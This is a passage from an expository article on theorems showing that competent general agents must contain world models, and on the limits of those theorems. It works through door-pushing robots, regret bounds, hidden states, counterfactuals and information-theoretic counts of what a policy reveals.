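Deeper goals soon stopped improving the estimates, probably because the agents' own knowledge of the probabilities was not much more accurate. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Counting outcomes over 100 tries estimates a probability of 0.2 with an average error of about 0.03, close to the error in the table.

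However, each of these agents was model-based and had learned its model from those steps. The recovery algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that it can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. The experiment does not test a network trained without a model.

The procedure would also reveal a mistaken model. If a robot's model gives the door a 50% chance of opening, the robot will switch at k = 5 in ten tries, and the observer will recover 0.45. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure recovers an agent's own model, errors included, if the agent acts nearly optimally by that model's predictions. Recovering the model could help someone forecast the agent's mistakes, but the result assumes that the agent has a model.

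### Goals for the next moment only

A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve at the next step. An observer cannot infer any limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

Suppose a rat must reach water in one move. If going left leads there 90% of the time and going right 10%, the best policy is to go left, and it still is if the figures are 51% and 50%. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, so an optimal policy is compatible with any probability.

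Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need world models only when they pursue goals with several steps. This conclusion does not depend on ties between actions. In any world, the differences between actions could be shrunk almost to zero without changing which action is best for any immediate goal. The policy would then reveal which action is better, but not how likely either is to work.

### Random choices and hidden states

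Many AI agents choose their actions partly at random, and few observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, using n for the number of tries.

For agents that choose at random, δ has to be below 0.5. Otherwise a robot could toss a coin for its first step on every goal and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer would learn nothing about the door from that step. Below that limit, the observer looks for the k at which the robot becomes more likely to step left than right. With δ = 0.2, p = 0.7 and 100 tries, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic agent.

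Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 7 openings in ten tries, or more than 7" covers 1,024 possible sequences of results, and about 10³⁰ for 100 tries. Each of his goals offers only two sequences, such as ten openings in a row or m failures in a row. If p = 0.7, ten openings have a probability of 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027. An optimal robot therefore prefers two failures to ten openings, but ten openings to three failures. These preferences imply that p is between about 0.70 and 0.755.

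Cifuentes's result for hidden states is stranger, because the theorem still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He explains that an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it, as often as the goal requires. Random wandering is therefore optimal after the first step, and only the first step depends on the door's probability. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without any information about the world. He adds that rewarding speed might also make the result false.

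This answers the question as Richens and colleagues framed it, but it weakens the natural reading of their theorem. An agent in a featureless fog could contain a model that is accurate in their sense but no use for navigation.

### Average performance and memory

Requiring good performance on every goal is unrealistic. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires it only on average, and also allows random choices. He describes the either-or goals as bets. If an agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, and the better bet has a probability of ½ + m of winning, then its regret is

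w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

When the better bet wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so a regret of 0.075 means that the agent chooses wrongly a tenth of the time. When the better bet wins 51% of the time, even an agent that is always wrong has a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore constrains the agent's choices mainly where the odds are clear. As the number of tries n grows, those cases are enough to recover an approximate model. (Like Cifuentes, Nayebi uses n for tries.)

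For partly hidden worlds, he proves that an agent with low enough regret must remember differences between histories that call for different bets. In the earlier example, a ball rolls behind a red box in one video and a blue box in another, and the final view is the same. Suppose an agent must bet on whether there is a ball behind the red box, and the answer is 95% likely to be yes after the first video and 95% likely to be no after the second. An agent whose memory is identical after both videos must bet the same way each time. Its average chance of winning is 50% when it could have been 95%, a relative regret of 47%. An agent with less regret than that must remember something that distinguishes the two videos.

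This result is weaker than recovering a model, and easier to accept. The agent must keep a distinction in memory, but it need not simulate the ball. Nayebi shows that even perfect choices on simple yes-or-no bets generally reveal only which outcome is more likely. To recover the probability itself, an observer can offer a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds until the agent switches its choice.

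He also warns that if "yes" is nearly always the right answer in a test, an agent that always answers "yes" (a constant policy) will have low regret without telling the cases apart. His theorems therefore require tests in which each answer is clearly right reasonably often.

Nayebi also proves, as a corollary, that if the right bet depends on a persistent hidden condition, such as which of two sets of rules is in force, a competent agent's memory must keep track of that condition. He compares such variables to emotions because they can influence many decisions at once, but this is an analogy and not part of the proof.

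### What would have happened otherwise

Even a perfect transition model leaves some causal questions open. Nayebi proves this with two machines that each toss a hidden fair coin and then light a lamp or leave it dark. In the first machine, the lamp lights on heads, whichever of two buttons someone presses. In the second, it lights on heads after button 0 but on tails after button 1.

In both machines, each button lights the lamp half the time, so their transition probabilities are identical. Suppose someone presses button 0 and the lamp lights, which means the coin came up heads. If they had pressed button 1 instead, the first machine would still have lit the lamp, but the second would have left it dark. Nobody can tell the machines apart by pressing buttons, however many times they try, because they can't press both buttons on the same toss.

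An agent can be optimal on all of Nayebi's test goals without information about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened on a particular occasion. A model extracted from such an agent may therefore not be enough to decide whether an agent's action caused a particular harm.

### Models of part of the world

An agent may be competent with only some actions in some situations. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of the theorem for this case. It covers only affordances, which are pairs of a state and an action where the action achieves what the agent intends. For example, picking up an uncovered block is an affordance when the robot arm is next to it, but not when the block is across the room. The theorem does not imply that the agent can predict what would happen if it tried to pick up the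 distant block.

They also let the agent exceed its regret limit on a small share of tasks. Their n is depth, as in Richens and colleagues' theorem. At a depth of 201, if the agent's success rate is within 0.1 of the best on all but 5% of tasks, the chance of an error above 0.09 is less than one in 2,000 by their formula.

That figure is probably too optimistic for real agents, because the proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. A robot with the wrong idea of how a door behaves will tend to fail many tasks that involve the door. The paper's experiments instead test whether a language model plans better when it considers only affordances. In a task with three simulated blocks, the version limited to affordances finished in five steps on average, while a version that considered every action did not finish within ten.

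### How much one policy reveals

These theorems assume agents that can pursue many goals. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, 2026) instead considers a policy that is optimal for a single reward. Such a policy carries |S| log₂|A| bits of information about its environment, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

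The formula follows from a symmetry argument. If an observer starts with no reason to expect any action to have different effects from any other, every policy is equally likely to be the best. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, so learning which is best provides 20 × log₂5, or about 46, bits of information.

This is much less than a full description of that world could require. Even if every action had one certain result, describing all the results could take 100 × log₂20, or about 432 bits. An agent trained for one purpose can therefore be perfect at it while its behaviour leaves most of its world undetermined. Each new goal can add information, because the agent's choice when pursuing it reveals another fact about the world.

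### Information the agent cannot use

According to Richens and colleagues, their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A robot that works entirely from tables could have a model in its policy without ever using it to plan.

The proof needs competence only on the either-or goals. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and using ten values of k for each gives 20,000 goals. A robot could pursue them with two tables, one listing the right first step for each goal and another with 400 entries giving a move from each state towards each target state. After its first step, the robot only has to keep returning to the right state and taking the right action, without counting its tries.

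An observer could question this robot and recover an approximate value for each of the 2,000 probabilities. But the robot itself can't generalise at all. If someone asks it to choose between repairing a machine and finding an engineer, neither table has an entry for that choice. The probabilities are implicit in its first steps, and working them out takes the observer's algorithm. The robot still has knowledge in the sense used by Richens and colleagues, who suggest that learning a few simple tasks can imply enough knowledge to generalise "(in principle)" to any task.

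The number of possible goals is a good argument that no table could satisfy the full definition, which requires competence at all goals up to the given depth. With 100 combinations of state and action, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of situations could each be a simple goal, even before goals are combined. But as with the size test for programs, this does not establish that the agent has a separable model.

Another reply is that the distinction matters less to an engineer who wants to predict the results of an agent's plans, because the engineer can extract the model and run it even if the agent cannot. Richens and colleagues propose this as a way to check the plans of agents that know more about their environment than their supervisors do. They also argue that because a general agent's policy contains a model, training the agent must be at least as hard as learning the model, so "model-free" training does not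 avoid the difficulty. The table-driven robot is not an objection to this argument, because the argument concerns information. The argument does depend on agents being competent at the right kinds of goals.

### Ordinary goals and bets

Competence at many goals, even very deep ones, does not by itself imply a world model. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that moves at random will reach every state in time, so it will achieve any goal of visiting a sequence of states "eventually", however long the sequence, without a model or even a sensible policy. The goals that reveal a model require the agent to compare probabilities.

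The goals in the proof test knowledge of probabilities very directly. With its first step, the robot answers the question "Will the door open more than k times in n tries?", and nothing it does afterwards requires further information about the world. A critic could say that the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, since an agent that correctly answers enough questions about probabilities must contain information about them.

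That is a fair description of the proof, but the theorem is still informative. Agents often have to choose between uncertain options, as the maintenance robot does, without anyone asking them for a probability. The theorem shows that many such choices can be used to estimate probabilities with guaranteed accuracy, which is not obvious in advance. Richens and colleagues also expect that other sets of tasks would be sufficient, although they have not identified everyday ones. Until someone does, the theorem applies best to agents that can weigh almost any pair of uncertain prospects. It gives much less reason to expect a model in an agent that does a thousand chores, each with one obviously best method.

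### Measuring the premise

To apply any of these theorems to a particular AI system, someone would have to measure its regret on suitable goals. None of the papers reports such a measurement for a trained neural network. A high average score on a benchmark of assorted tasks is not a substitute, because it does not show how the system would choose as k changes.

Some of the goals would be impractical to test by watching whether the agent succeeds. With p = 0.7, the probability of 100 openings in a row is about 3 in 10¹⁶, so an agent could have almost no regret on a goal that includes such a run and still never achieve it in a human lifetime. The original "at most k" goals avoid this problem because the better alternative always has at least a 50% chance of success.

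The procedure also penalises agents that learn as they go. A sensible person faced with an unfamiliar door might push it a few times before deciding how often it sticks, but the agent's first step commits it before it can try the door. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need to learn during a task when nobody can learn a good model beforehand, but an agent that relies on such learning could be very capable and still fail to meet their definition.

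Richens and colleagues mention agents trained to follow new instructions written in the same logical language as the theorem's goals, and these are promising systems to test. An experimenter could put one in a small simulated world with known probabilities, record its first move as k rises, and check whether that move switches at the values of k those probabilities imply. Agents trained without an explicit model would be the most informative to test, because the 20-state experiment did not include any.
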